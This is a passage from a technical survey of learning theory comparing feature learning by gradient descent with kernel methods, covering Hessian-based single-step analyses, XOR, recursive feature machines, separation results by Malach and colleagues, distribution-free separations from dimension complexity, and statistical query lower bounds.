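2. Take one large gradient step, of size about √d, on the hidden weights, with a weight penalty that cancels their initial values.
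3. Redraw the biases of the hidden units at random.
4. Train only the output weights, which amounts to ridge regression on the new features.

The network's output is zero at the start, so the gradient for a hidden unit depends only on the correlation between the label and the derivative of that unit. For a unit with weights w and output weight a, Damian and colleagues expand it as

−2a · Hw/√(2π) + smaller terms,

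where H is the average Hessian of the target, the matrix of its expected second derivatives. The target does not vary in irrelevant directions, so Hw always lies in the space of relevant ones. The linear part of the target would add a larger term that is the same for every unit, up to the factor a, which is why the first stage removes it.

One example is the target (h₂(⟨u, x⟩) + h₄(⟨u, x⟩))/√2, where h₂ and h₄ are Hermite polynomials. The average second derivative of h₄ is zero, so only h₂ contributes to the Hessian H, which satisfies Hw = ⟨u, w⟩u. After the step, every hidden unit points approximately along u. The units have different slopes and biases, so they act as random features of the single number ⟨u, x⟩, and their combinations can also fit h₄.

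The d² in the sample count comes from noise in the gradient. A random w overlaps with u by only about 1/√d, so the useful part of the gradient has length about 1/√d. Averaging over n samples leaves a random error in each of the d coordinates, with total length about √(d/n). This error is smaller than the useful part only if n is larger than about d².

The proof also requires H to have rank r, so that its range includes every relevant direction. The target h₃(⟨u, x⟩) fails this condition. Its average Hessian is zero, so the first-order term vanishes. Damian and colleagues show that without the condition, algorithms restricted to noisy correlations can need resources that grow as a power of d, with an exponent proportional to the degree.

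In an experiment on the example target with d = 10 and noisy labels, random features and the tangent kernel fitted only h₂, leaving an error of ½, as the theory predicts. The trained network's error fell almost to zero, even with 100 hidden units.

In a second experiment, Damian and colleagues checked that the network had learned reusable features. They first trained it on a target that combined h₂ and h₃, then retrained only the output weights on h₃ alone. When the first stage used at least d² samples, a handful in the second stage were enough to beat the null predictor's error. The second stage needed about d³ samples when the first used very few. For general targets, the researchers prove that retraining takes about r^k samples, regardless of d.

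### XOR with both layers trained together

These proofs treat the first step differently from the rest, and Damian and colleagues also train the layers separately. Glasgow (2023), in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, analysed a more standard method on a simpler target. The inputs are uniform bits, the label is −x₁x₂, and the learner is not told which two bits determine the label. Minibatch SGD on the logistic loss trains both layers of a two-layer ReLU network together, at a single learning rate.

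Glasgow proved that the network's loss goes to zero as d grows if the number of samples is d times a power of log d. The tangent kernel needs about d² samples. Up to logarithmic factors, no algorithm that treats all rotations of the input space alike can succeed with fewer samples than the network. The power of the logarithm is unspecified, so the theorem does not establish how large d must be before the network needs fewer samples than the kernel.

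Neither bit correlates with the label on its own, so the network starts near a saddle point, where the gradient is small. It leaves the saddle in two phases. In the first, the output is close to zero and the hidden units evolve almost independently. The label is +1 when the two bits differ, so a unit with a positive output weight should point along (1, −1) in the first two coordinates, and one with a negative output weight should point along (1, 1).

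The Hessian calculation above explains roughly what happens. For this target, Hw is (−w₂, −w₁) in the first two coordinates, which equals w if w points along (1, −1) and −w if it points along (1, 1). In a unit with a positive output weight, gradient descent therefore weakens the component along (1, 1) and strengthens the useful component, along (1, −1). The useful component grows exponentially because its growth rate is proportional to its size. It starts at about 1/√d of the weight vector's length, so its growth phase lasts for a time proportional to log d.

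This also suggests why training with many steps needs only about d samples, while a single step needs d². After a single step, the useful part of the gradient has to outweigh the noise from all d coordinates combined. With many steps, it only has to outweigh the noise in its own direction, which is about 1/√n for a batch of n samples. The useful part then compounds from step to step, while noise in other directions accumulates more slowly because each batch is fresh.

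In the second phase, a few units already point mainly in useful directions. Their hidden and output weights make each other grow faster. These units come to dominate the network, and their contributions adjust until the loss is small on all four combinations of the two bits. Because of this feedback, only a small fraction of units have to find the right direction in the first phase. If only the hidden layer trained and all output weights had the same size, irrelevant components might grow at a similar rate.

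Earlier proofs also showed that XOR can be learned with roughly d samples, but Glasgow notes that they relied on changes to the method. Some used an architecture and training procedure that made the network follow its second-order approximation. Another assumed that the learner knew which coordinate axes the target used. Glasgow's theorem avoids these changes but covers only one target, and it still requires small initial weights and batches of more than d samples.

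The following table compares the four results, leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors.

| Result | Samples for the trained model | Cost for fixed features | Main simplifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malach and colleagues, biased parities | 4^k/α² | d^k features for an edge well above α/2 | Built-in product; one large step |
| Daniely and Malach, parities | Not given | Features or norm exponential in k | Exact gradients; special first step; inputs reveal the relevant bits |
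| Damian and colleagues, degree-k polynomials of r directions | d²r + dr^k | d^k samples | One hidden-layer step; redrawn biases; full-rank Hessian |
| Glasgow, XOR | d | d² samples for the tangent kernel | One target; small initial weights; large batches |

### Kernels that reweight their inputs

Kernel methods can also find relevant directions if they are allowed to change the kernel after seeing labels. One way is to fit a predictor f̂, measure how strongly it responds to each direction in the input space, and stretch the inputs along the directions that matter most. The average gradient outer product measures this response:

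M = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f̂(xᵢ) ∇f̂(xᵢ)ᵀ.

The gradient here is taken with respect to the input, not the weights. M is a d × d matrix whose entry (j, l) is the average product of the derivatives of f̂ with respect to xⱼ and x_l. If f̂ depends only on ⟨u, x⟩, its gradient always points along u, so u is the only direction in which M is nonzero.

Recursive feature machines, the method that learned modular addition in the experiments above, use M as follows:

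1. Start with M equal to the identity matrix.
2. Fit a kernel predictor in which M determines the distance between inputs, for example with K(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′)/L) for a fixed L.
3. Replace M by a power of the predictor's average gradient outer product, usually its square root.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

Tomàs and colleagues credit the algorithm to Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2024), who observed that the average gradient outer product of a neural network correlates closely with the covariance of its weights throughout training. In modular addition, M develops blocks whose entries depend only on the difference between two positions, modulo p. The inputs had no numerical order, so the method must have learned this cyclic structure from the labels.

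Every step is ordinary kernel regression, but the dimension bound applies only to the first fit because the kernel depends on the labels from the second fit on. The lower bounds therefore apply to kernel methods only when their features are fixed.

### Finding directions before predicting well

*Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (Zhu, Davis and colleagues, 2026) proves that a poor first fit can provide good features for the second. The inputs are uniform bits, and the target is a polynomial of r unknown directions. Kernel ridge regression is fit once, with d^(q+δ) samples for a whole number q and some δ between 0 and 1. The predictor learns only the part of the target with degree at most q, as in the step-by-step learning curves above. But if that part varies in all r directions, the top r eigenvectors of M recover the space of relevant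 directions.

For the target h₁(⟨u, x⟩) + h₄(⟨u, x⟩), about d^1.5 samples are enough to find u. At that point the predictor has learned only h₁, and half the variance remains unexplained. An ordinary kernel method would need about d⁴ samples to learn h₄, but given u, a learner only has to fit a one-dimensional function.

The theorem also requires that the directions not be concentrated on very few coordinates. In experiments with d = 100, the first fit recovered the relevant directions, but its test error was still large. Further rounds of a recursive feature machine reduced the error.

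Zhu and colleagues prove that the first update stretches the inputs along the relevant directions by a factor that grows with d. Ghorbani and colleagues showed, using their effective dimension, that extra variance in those directions helps a kernel. It is still a conjecture that the second fit improves, and the predicted gain from one update is modest. With d^1.5 samples, the effective dimension would fall from d to about d^0.875, which for d = 10,000 is a drop to roughly 3,200.

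### Several rounds of reweighting

When only a few coordinates matter, the method can use one weight per coordinate instead of a full matrix. Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Iteratively reweighted kernel machines efficiently learn sparse functions*, proved guarantees for several rounds of such an algorithm:

1. Start with weights w₁ = … = w_d = 1.
2. Draw n fresh examples, multiply coordinate j of every input by √wⱼ, and fit kernel ridge regression.
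3. Set each wⱼ to the average squared derivative of the predictor with respect to xⱼ, plus a small constant.
4. Rescale the weights so that they add up to d, and return to step 2.

The small constant matters because a weight of zero would stay at zero in every later round, even if its coordinate turned out to be relevant.

The simplest case is the target x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂x₃, which has the same structure as the majority of three bits. The linear part again identifies the three coordinates, and here the second fit can use them. Zhu and colleagues prove that one reweighting is enough to learn the whole target from slightly more than d samples, instead of about d³.

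The target x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ is harder because it has no linear part, and its first term involves only two of the four relevant coordinates. With d = 100, there are 3.9 million products of four coordinates. The dimension bound implies that an ordinary kernel method with 10,000 samples leaves more than 99% of the second term's variance unexplained, on average over the possible choices of coordinates.

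The reweighted method can make progress with even fewer samples. If n is d^1.6, or about 1,600, it is below the d² threshold for a quadratic term, so the first predictor is no better than the null predictor, but its derivatives are still informative. The weights of x₁ and x₂ are of order d^−0.8, or 0.025, while those of irrelevant coordinates are at most of order 1/d, or 0.01, ignoring constants. Later rounds amplify this difference. Once x₁ and x₂ have large weights, x₁x₂x₃x₄ is about as hard to detect as a product of two unknown coordinates, so x₃ and x₄ gain weight as well. The kernel then effectively fits a function of four variables.

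Zhu and colleagues prove that a fixed number of rounds learns this target from d^c samples, for any c above 1.5. They ran up to ten rounds with d = 100, on uniform bits and on Gaussian inputs, and compared the results with fully connected networks trained with Adam. They tried networks with depths of 2 to 6 and widths of 128 to 512, and reported the best test error. The reweighted kernel outperformed the networks on both kinds of input. The theory would have suggested the opposite, because the best guarantee they cite for a two-layer network on targets of this kind requires only about d samples, with a new one used at each training step.

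This algorithm requires the relevant features to be individual coordinates. If we rotate the inputs, we need the full matrix M. In an experiment on a rotated target, the matrix version still learned the relevant directions, but it took more samples and about four times as many rounds.

Zhu and colleagues also tested their method on 121 tabular classification tasks. Its average accuracy was 84.7%, close to the 85.2% of recursive feature machines and ahead of random forests (80.0%) and neural networks (78.5%). On CIFAR-10 images, with labels computed from a few of 200 randomly chosen pixels, reweighted kernels and neural networks performed about equally well.

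## What success by gradient descent implies about kernels

On the biased parities, gradient descent reached zero loss even though the tangent kernel at initialization had an edge of only about 0.0003. The first gradient step relied on the same correlations that produced this edge. Malach and colleagues asked whether gradient descent always needs such an edge at initialization or can learn a problem on which every kernel is useless. The answer depends on the network's output before training and on whether the kernel may be tailored to the input distribution.

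### Networks that start at zero output

Let C² be an upper bound on the squared length of a network's gradient features plus its squared output, for all weights and inputs. Gradient descent with accuracy τ succeeds only if it reaches a low loss for every choice of gradient estimates within distance τ of the true population gradients. Suppose the network outputs zero on every input before training, and gradient descent then succeeds in beating the null predictor under squared loss. By Theorem 1 of Malach and colleagues, the tangent kernel at initialization has an edge of at least

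τ²/(2C²).

To prove this, let φ(x) be the gradient features at initialization and let v = E[yφ(x)]. Because the output is zero, the gradient of the loss is −v. If ‖v‖ ≤ τ, the zero vector is an admissible estimate of the gradient. The weights then do not change, so zero is admissible again at every later step, and training ends with the null predictor. Success therefore requires ‖v‖ > τ.

Now take the kernel predictor h(x) = s⟨v, φ(x)⟩/‖v‖ for some s > 0. Its correlation with the label is s‖v‖, which is more than sτ, and its mean square is at most s²C². Its edge is therefore at least

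sτ − ½s²C²,

and choosing s = τ/C² gives the bound. The same argument works for any smooth loss, with an extra factor for the loss's curvature.

Averaging the gradient over n examples gives a τ of about C/√n, so the guaranteed edge is about 1/(2n). With a million examples per step, the edge could be as small as one part in two million. A kernel method could still find an edge this small, because the predictor h has norm at most τ/C. The standard guarantee for kernels then requires on the order of C²/τ² samples, about as many as one gradient step uses.

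We can also use the proof to limit what gradient descent can learn. Let N be the number of 5-sparse parities on 100 uniform bits, the class from the earlier example. By the norm calculation for kernels, at least one of these parities has ‖v‖ ≤ C/√N. Unless τ is smaller than C/√N, a network that starts at zero output is not guaranteed to learn every target even weakly, regardless of its architecture or the number of steps. A τ that small corresponds to averaging each gradient over about 75 million examples.

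In this argument, errors in the gradient are adversarial, since they can cancel v exactly. Sampling errors are random and spread over all directions in weight space, so training on real samples may succeed with fewer examples than the theorem suggests.

The two-bit version of the biased parities shows how small the edge can be. The label is x₁x₂, and each bit has a correlation of α/2 with it. A direct calculation gives the best linear predictor an edge of

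(α²/4)/(1 + α/4).

For α = 0.02 this is about 0.0001, yet one gradient step with accuracy τ = 0.005 reaches zero loss. Malach and colleagues call this Separation 1. They bound the kernel's edge by a multiple of τ/C, which leaves a quadratic gap to Theorem 1. The exact calculation closes that gap by showing that the edge shrinks like τ², so the theorem is correct up to a constant factor.

Separation 2 is the earlier result on biased parities with k = log₂ d. It covers all kernels with polynomially many features or polynomial norm, including those tailored to the input distribution.

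### Networks that start at a nonzero output

If the initial output f is not zero, the gradient of the loss has two parts:

E[f(x)φ(x)] − E[yφ(x)].

The first part does not involve the labels, so the weights can move even if the labels are uncorrelated with every gradient feature. The direction in which they move depends on the input distribution.

Malach and colleagues built an example in which this is enough to learn. Let S be an unknown set of at least two of the d bits. With probability 1 − α, the input is uniform and the label is the parity x_S. With probability α, the input is one fixed vector, with +1 on the bits in S and −1 on the rest, and the label is a fair coin flip. Each bit in S averages α and every other bit averages −α, so S can be identified from the inputs. The labels average zero and are uncorrelated with each bit.

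Near θ = 0, the model outputs approximately

−1 + 2⟨θ, x + (5/3)α𝟏⟩,

where 𝟏 is the vector of ones. On average the output is too low by 1, so gradient descent raises it by increasing the weights. The weights on bits with a higher average grow faster. The gradient is −16α/3 for bits in S and −4α/3 for the others, and a step of size 3/(4αd) moves the weights to

- θⱼ = 4/d for j in S
- θⱼ = 1/d for j outside S.

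As with the biased parities, a fixed subnetwork then outputs the product of all bits whose weights are at least 3/d. The model computes x_S exactly, so its only loss is the α caused by the random labels.

The features of the tangent kernel at initialization are the individual bits and a constant. None of these correlates with the label, so the kernel's edge is zero. This is Separation 3, which holds even with two bits. Theorem 1 therefore fails without the assumption that the initial output is zero.

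No other kernel chosen without knowing the input distribution does much better. There are N = 2ᵈ − d − 1 possible sets S, and any kernel with p features has an edge of at most p/(2N) for at least one of these sets. With d = 100 and a million features, this bound is about 4 × 10⁻²⁵. A similar bound holds for kernels of polynomial norm, and the two bounds together form Separation 4.

Separation 4 and Theorem 1 together show that no polynomial-size network can learn these parities from a zero starting output with polynomially accurate gradients. To do so, its tangent kernel would need an inverse-polynomial edge, and no such kernel has one. Whether a problem is learnable can therefore depend on the starting output.

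### Kernels that depend on the input distribution

Knowing the input distribution would make the same problem easy, because a kernel could use x_S as a feature. More generally, Theorem 2 of Malach and colleagues shows that for squared loss and a known input distribution, if gradient descent succeeds from any starting output, then some kernel of polynomial size has at least an inverse-polynomial edge.

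The proof uses a second training run on the same inputs, with every label replaced by zero and with exact gradients. Its weights θ̃₀, θ̃₁, …, θ̃_T depend on the input distribution but not on the real labels. At each of these points, the gradient for the real labels differs from the zero-label gradient by the vector vₜ, the correlation of the labels with the gradient features there. Two cases are possible:

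- If some vₜ is longer than τ, the calculation from Theorem 1 gives the tangent kernel at θ̃ₜ an edge of more than τ²/(2C²).
- If every vₜ has length at most τ, the zero-label gradients are admissible estimates of the real ones. Gradient descent on the real labels may then follow the zero-label run to its end. Since it succeeds with some edge γ, the network at θ̃_T must have that edge. The tangent features in this theorem include the network's own output, so the kernel at θ̃_T has the edge too.

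A kernel that combines the features from all T + 1 points therefore has an edge of at least min(γ, τ²/(2C²)). If the network has p weights, this kernel has (T + 1)(p + 1) features.

Malach and colleagues state the theorem for a kernel drawn at random from the T + 1 points, and give its average edge as at least min(γ/(T + 1), τ²/(2C²)). Their proof supports only a weaker bound, in which both terms are divided by T + 1. The two bounds differ by a polynomial factor, which does not affect the conclusion.

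The table compares the four separations.

| Separation | Starting output | Kernels covered | Largest kernel edge | Loss after gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Zero | Tangent kernel at initialization | Arbitrarily small | 0 |
| 2 | Zero | All of polynomial size or norm, even if tailored to the inputs | Below any chosen inverse polynomial | 0 |
| 3 | Nonzero | Tangent kernel at initialization | 0 | Arbitrarily small |
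| 4 | Nonzero | All of polynomial size or norm, if chosen without knowing the input distribution | Exponentially small | Arbitrarily small |

### When gradient descent amplifies a weak edge

For a network that starts at zero output, gradient descent amplifies the tangent kernel's edge. A small first step of size η changes the output by about η⟨v, φ(x)⟩, a multiple of the weak kernel predictor in the proof of Theorem 1. Later steps can change the features and reach errors that no kernel of reasonable size can match.

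Most random initializations give small but nonzero outputs. Malach and colleagues note that Theorem 1 still gives an edge over the null predictor if the initial loss exceeds the null predictor's by less than the guaranteed edge. If the initial output is uncorrelated with the labels, its root mean square must therefore be below τ/C. This is strict, since τ/C is about 0.001 for gradients averaged over a million examples. Daniely and Malach avoided the problem by pairing the hidden units.

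With a larger starting output and a known input distribution, a kernel with an edge still exists, but it may not be the tangent kernel at initialization. In the example with the revealing inputs, the zero-label run finds the set S in its first step because the real labels do not affect that step. Gradient descent in this example amplifies the edge of a kernel built from the inputs. Gradient descent can succeed without any useful kernel only if the starting output is nonzero and the kernel must be chosen before the input distribution is known.

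### Learning under every input distribution

In Separation 4, each target has its own input distribution, so the distribution reveals which target is being learned. The other positive results for gradient descent described so far also rely on particular input distributions. A learner that must succeed under every input distribution cannot rely on the properties of a particular one, and might lose its advantage over fixed features.

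In *Is the Power of Deep Learning over Linear Models Inherently Distribution Dependent?*, an open problem posed at the Conference on Learning Theory (COLT), Feldman, Kamath and Srebro (2026) asked whether linear models can also learn anything that gradient descent on a benign neural network can learn under every input distribution. They measured linear models by dimension complexity, the number of fixed features needed to write every classifier in the class as the sign of a linear combination of those features. The question then becomes whether the running time of gradient descent must be at least proportional to the dimension complexity. They asked a parallel question about statistical query (SQ) algorithms, which receive approximate averages of functions of the input and label that they choose.

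The word "benign", or "natural" in later papers, excludes answers that rely on specially constructed networks. Parities on d bits have a dimension complexity of at least 2^(d/2), but Gaussian elimination learns them quickly under every input distribution. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) and *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021) show that SGD on a specially constructed network can simulate other learning algorithms, including Gaussian elimination. An answer based on such a network would be valid, but it would not tell us anything about the networks people train in practice.

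If every function in a class is a linear classifier over the same few fixed features, the class can be learned under every distribution by fitting a linear classifier to those features. *A General Characterization of the Statistical Query Complexity* (2016) notes that SQ algorithms can also do this, using resources polynomial in the dimension complexity, which is the smallest number of features that suffices. Feldman and colleagues asked whether, conversely, every class that SQ algorithms can learn efficiently under every distribution has low dimension complexity.

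The earlier results on margin complexity prove the converse for correlational queries, up to polynomial factors. General statistical queries also include averages over the inputs alone, such as how often two bits agree. For any class that separates SQ learning from dimension complexity, the learner must therefore use information about the inputs, as it did with the revealing inputs in Separation 4.

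Karchmer and Malach (2025), in *The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent*, gave some evidence that gradient descent would not have a large advantage over kernel methods. They studied minibatch SGD in which each entry of the gradient is rounded to a multiple of c, with batches large enough for the rounding to hide most of the sampling noise. Suppose T steps of this training on p weights learn a class under every input distribution. They conclude that, for any prior distribution over the targets, a number of random features polynomial in Tp/c² can approximate most targets. In their proof, the features are other targets drawn from the same prior, and boosting combines them into an accurate predictor.

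The proof starts with a target and an input drawn independently, so the conclusion is safest for input distributions that do not depend on the target. The polynomial is also very large, roughly the 24th power of the SQ dimension. Coarse rounding of the gradients is essential, because SGD with precise enough gradients can learn parities, which are hard for random features.

Even so, the result does not bound dimension complexity, which requires the correct sign on every input for every target. Karchmer and Malach give a class of functions on d bits. They state that the number of random features needed for most targets in this class depends only on the accuracy, while the dimension complexity is at least 2^(c·d^¼) for some constant c > 0.

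### A class that separates SQ learning from dimension complexity

Patel (2026), in *A Separation Between Distribution-Free SQ Learning and Dimension Complexity*, showed that the answer to the SQ question is no. The input has d = m³ bits, divided into m known blocks of m² bits each. A target assigns one conjunction to each block and outputs +1 if at least one conjunction is true. With m = 2, for example, the input has two blocks of four bits, and one target is "(bit 1 is on and bit 3 is off) or bit 6 is on".

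The lower bound on dimension complexity comes from a 2010 theorem by Razborov and Sherstov. They studied the table of signs given by an AND of m ORs, in which each OR checks whether two strings of m² bits have a 1 in the same position. They proved that any real matrix with the same signs has rank at least 2^(cm) for some constant c > 0. Reversing every sign and fixing one of the two strings gives a target in Patel's class. A feature map for the class would give a matrix whose rank is at most the number of features, so the dimension complexity is also at least 2^(cm).

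For the upper bound, Patel first constructs a weak learner. If the two labels are far enough from equally likely, a constant prediction is already slightly better than chance. Otherwise, the target is +1 with probability close to ½. Since at least one of the m conjunctions is true whenever the target is +1, some conjunction T is true with probability at least 1/(3m). Now predict +1 exactly when T is true. This is correct on every negative example, because all the conjunctions are false there, and also on every example where T is true. Its accuracy is therefore at least

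½ − 1/(10m) + 1/(3m) ≥ ½ + 1/(5m).

The learner does not know T, but it can search each block for the best conjunction. Because T disagrees with many of the labels, this task is called agnostic learning. A recent SQ algorithm by Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren does this on m² bits with exp(m^(2/3)) queries, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, and a correspondingly small tolerance. Boosting then raises the accuracy to 99% with a similar number of queries and a similar tolerance.

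The running time is thus exponential in roughly m^(2/3), while the dimension complexity is exponential in m. To make the running time polynomial, Patel lets the class depend on only about (log n)^4.5 of the n input bits. The dimension complexity then still exceeds any polynomial in n.

The margin complexity result implies that no CSQ algorithm can learn this class this efficiently under every distribution, so Patel's learner must also use averages that depend only on the inputs. Patel notes that stronger separations were already known for learners that are given the input distribution.

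### A neural network for the same class

Patel's algorithm is not a way of training neural networks. Barzilai (2026), in *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features*, proved that gradient training of a two-layer ReLU network can learn the same class under every input distribution. Each hidden unit receives the bits of one block and their negations. Barzilai calls these literals, and exactly m² of the 2m² literals in a block are true on any input. Training has two stages:

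1. Take one step on the hidden layer, which moves each weight and bias by 1 against the sign of its gradient, or leaves it unchanged if its gradient is zero. When computing this gradient, add independent Gaussian noise to every hidden bias for every example in the batch, then discard the noise.
2. Fix the hidden layer and train the output weights by SGD on the logistic loss, which is a convex problem.

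The noise in the first stage switches each hidden unit on for a random subset of the batch. Most subsets are useless, but the network is wide enough that some units are on for exactly the right small set U of positive examples. For such a unit, the gradient is nonzero only for literals that are true somewhere in U. The step adds 1 to the weights of these literals and leaves the others almost at zero. Since exactly m² literals are true on every input, the unit's input becomes approximately

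constant − (number of true literals in Z),

where Z is the set of literals that are false on every example in U. The hidden unit has become a counter.

If the conjunction on a block of four bits is "bits 1 and 2 are on", and U contains the two examples 1101 and 1110, then the only literals false on both examples are "bit 1 is off" and "bit 2 is off". The unit therefore counts how many of the conjunction's conditions an input violates, and the conjunction is true exactly when the count is zero.

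In larger blocks, Z usually also contains some irrelevant literals. Barzilai shows that a small U is enough to make Z adequate, meaning that Z contains every violation and inputs satisfying the conjunction rarely have more than r true literals in Z. The proof starts with no examples and repeatedly adds any example in the batch that satisfies the conjunction but has more than r true literals in the current Z. Each addition removes more than r literals from Z, so the process stops after at most about 2m²/r additions.

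The output layer then has to turn these counters into the conjunction, which requires a function that equals 1 when there are no violations and is close to 0 for one to r violations. A polynomial of degree about √r can do this, up to logarithmic factors. Combinations of hidden units with different biases and random initial weights can represent the polynomial and also set the result to zero when the count is above r. Adding the results for the m blocks gives approximately the right sign.

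The choice of r determines the width. A particular subset of 2m²/r examples is rare enough that the network needs a width exponential in about m²/r to contain units that are on for it. The polynomial needs a width exponential in about √r. The two costs balance at r = m^(4/3), where both exponents are m^(2/3). The number of samples times the number of parameters, which determines the running time, is then at most

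exp(O(m^(2/3) log²(m/ε))),

compared with a dimension complexity of at least 2^(cm). In terms of a time budget R, there is a class that the network learns within time R but whose dimension complexity is at least R raised to a power of order (log R)^(1/3).

### How far the separation reaches

The gap grows faster than any polynomial, so a bound proportional to dimension complexity cannot hold for all gradient training that one might call natural. But the gap is asymptotic. If we set every constant to 1 and ε to 0.1, the exponent in the resources the network needs falls below m only once m reaches about 70 million, when inputs have more than 10²³ bits.

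Whether Barzilai's training counts as natural is debatable. The network is divided into the same blocks as the target, so training does not have to find which bits belong together. The first stage uses a sign step and added noise, and only the second stage resembles ordinary SGD. Separate stages and a single hidden-layer step are common in theoretical work, including several of the feature-learning results above. But here the single step succeeds largely because the network is wide enough to sample very many random subsets of the batch. Barzilai leaves open whether ordinary SGD without added noise can achieve a similar separation.

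In *VALG*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) narrow the COLT question to T steps of SGD on a fully connected ReLU network with S parameters, and ask whether the dimension complexity is then at most a constant times TS. Barzilai's result does not answer this version because its network is not fully connected.

VALG, an AI system for research in learning theory, proved a positive answer for the special case where the network has two layers and no biases, every target changes sign when the input does, and the error is below about 1/(2d). Because max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z, the part of such a network's output that changes sign with the input is linear. Any target it learns this accurately under every distribution must therefore be a linear classifier of the raw bits, which needs only d features. The result does not cover Barzilai's class, whose targets do not have this symmetry.

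Barzilai's proof also suggests that the labels contribute little to the learned features. The set Z depends only on the inputs in U, and the first stage uses labels mainly to pick positive examples for U. One could instead take a batch of unlabelled inputs, form Z for every small subset and every block, and multiply each cutoff "at most r true literals in Z" by every product of up to about m^(2/3) literals, again up to logarithmic factors. This gives a number of features exponential in about m^(2/3), and Barzilai's approximation argument shows that some linear combination of them predicts the target well. A linear method on these features would need roughly as much computation as the network. Its features depend on the inputs but not on the labels, so they are still fixed features in the sense of the earlier kernel bounds. The separation is between the network and feature maps chosen before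 seeing the inputs.

Dimension complexity also requires exact representation, while the network may make errors on a fraction ε of inputs. The lower bound does not rule out approximating every target in the class with a moderate number of random features drawn without knowledge of the input distribution. Ruling this out would be difficult because of the link to threshold circuits that Kamath and colleagues found.

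## Statistical queries and gradient descent as a query algorithm

The dimension bound applies only to features chosen before the learner sees the labels, so it does not limit a network whose features change during training. Such a network still learns about the labels only through gradients, which are averages over the data. The statistical query (SQ) model gives lower bounds for every algorithm that accesses the data only through approximate averages, even if it chooses each average based on the previous ones.

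### Learning from approximate averages

Kearns (1998), in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries*, introduced the statistical query model to find out which learning algorithms can tolerate wrong labels. The learner sends an oracle a function φ(x, y) with values between −1 and 1 and a tolerance τ, and the oracle returns some number within τ of E[φ(x, y)]. The learner never sees individual examples. If φ(x, y) = x₃y, for instance, the oracle returns an estimate of the correlation between the third coordinate and the label. Researchers prove lower bounds by assuming that the oracle returns the least helpful number in the permitted range.

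An SQ algorithm is efficient if the number of queries, 1/τ and the time to evaluate each query are all polynomial. Without limits on τ and on the size of φ's values, the model would be too powerful. Blum, Furst and colleagues (1994), in *Weakly Learning DNF and Characterizing Statistical Query Learning Using Fourier Analysis*, point out that with τ = 0 and uniformly random input bits, a learner could find the label of any input by asking whether that input occurs with the label +1. Szörényi (2009), in *Characterizing Statistical Query Learning*, notes that a single query with large enough values could reveal almost the whole target.

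A learner with real examples can replace the oracle by averaging φ over them. Suppose it fixes q queries in advance. By Hoeffding's inequality, all q averages are within τ of their expectations with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of examples is at least

n = 2 ln(2q/δ)/τ².

For 1,000 queries with τ = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 244,000 examples. If later queries depend on earlier answers, the learner can draw a fresh sample for each query. Kearns instead reuses a single sample and replaces q in the formula with the number of different queries the algorithm might make.

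### Correlational queries and label noise

The correlational queries described earlier ask only for averages of the form E[y g(x)]. When labels are +1 or −1, we can write any query as

φ(x, y) = ½[φ(x, 1) + φ(x, −1)] + y · ½[φ(x, 1) − φ(x, −1)].

The first bracket does not involve the label, so a learner that knows the input distribution can compute its average without a query. The rest is a correlational query with values between −1 and 1. So for binary labels and a known input distribution, correlational queries are as powerful as general ones at the same tolerance. In *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms*, Reyzin (2020) credits this decomposition to Bshouty and Feldman.

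The decomposition also explains why SQ algorithms tolerate label noise. Suppose noise flips each label with probability ν < ½. Averages over the inputs alone do not change, but every correlation with the label shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ν, so the learner can divide by this factor to recover the true value. With ν = 0.4, the factor is 1/5, so the learner must estimate the noisy correlations five times as accurately, which takes about 25 times as many samples. Kearns proved that every class with an efficient SQ algorithm can also be learned efficiently from noisy labels, at any noise rate below ½. If the learner doesn't know the rate, it can try a range of guesses and keep the hypothesis that agrees best with the noisy data.

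Kearns also found that almost every class then known to be efficiently learnable from examples had an efficient SQ algorithm. The main exception was parities, for which a single wrong label can make Gaussian elimination fail. However, a class can be hard for SQ algorithms and still be efficiently learnable from noisy examples. In *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, Blum, Kalai and Wasserman (2000) gave a polynomial-time algorithm for noisy parities on the first log d · log log d bits (up to a constant), a class that no efficient SQ algorithm can learn.

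Correlational queries are weaker than general ones when the learner does not know the input distribution, because the learner then cannot compute the label-free average. Reyzin cites Feldman's result that linear classifiers can be learned efficiently under every input distribution with general queries, but not with correlational queries alone.

They are also weaker for real-valued labels, because a general query can depend on y² or any other function of y. When the labels have no noise, general queries can be unreasonably powerful. Suppose the target is one of 100 million distinct polynomials and the inputs are Gaussian. The learner can ask for the probability that y = p(x) for at least one polynomial p in the first half of the list. Two distinct polynomials agree with probability 0 on a Gaussian input, so the answer is 1 if the target is in that half and 0 otherwise. Each such query halves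 the list of candidates, so 27 queries identify the target even at a tolerance of ⅓.

*Gradient Descent for One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Vempala and Wilmes, 2019) avoids this problem by allowing only queries that are correlational or change gradually with y. In another version, Vempala and Wilmes add Gaussian noise to the labels. They construct families of degree-k polynomials on the sphere for which doing significantly better than a constant prediction takes d^(Ω(k)) queries at inverse-polynomial tolerance, where Ω(k) means at least a constant times k. About k log d samples would contain enough information for a learner to succeed.

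### Why many uncorrelated targets require many queries

The lower bound on the number of queries uses the same inequality as the dimension bound. Take N targets h₁, …, h_N with mean square 1 and Gram matrix G, and let the oracle answer 0 to every correlational query g. This answer is valid for hᵢ unless |E[hᵢg]| > τ. The squared correlations of g with all the targets sum to at most ‖G‖, so each answer rules out at most ‖G‖/τ² targets.

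The learner receives the same zeros for all the remaining targets, so it outputs the same predictor for all of them. After rescaling to mean square 1, that predictor also has a correlation above τ with at most ‖G‖/τ² targets. Learning every target even this weakly therefore requires (q + 1)‖G‖/τ² ≥ N, or

q ≥ Nτ²/‖G‖ − 1.

If the pairwise correlations are at most 1/N in absolute value, ‖G‖ is below 2 and the learner needs about Nτ²/2 queries. Szörényi gives an elementary proof of essentially this bound, simplifying a longer argument by Blum, Furst and colleagues. Randomizing the algorithm does not help much, because if the target is random, an algorithm that makes q queries succeeds with probability at most (q + 1)‖G‖/(Nτ²).

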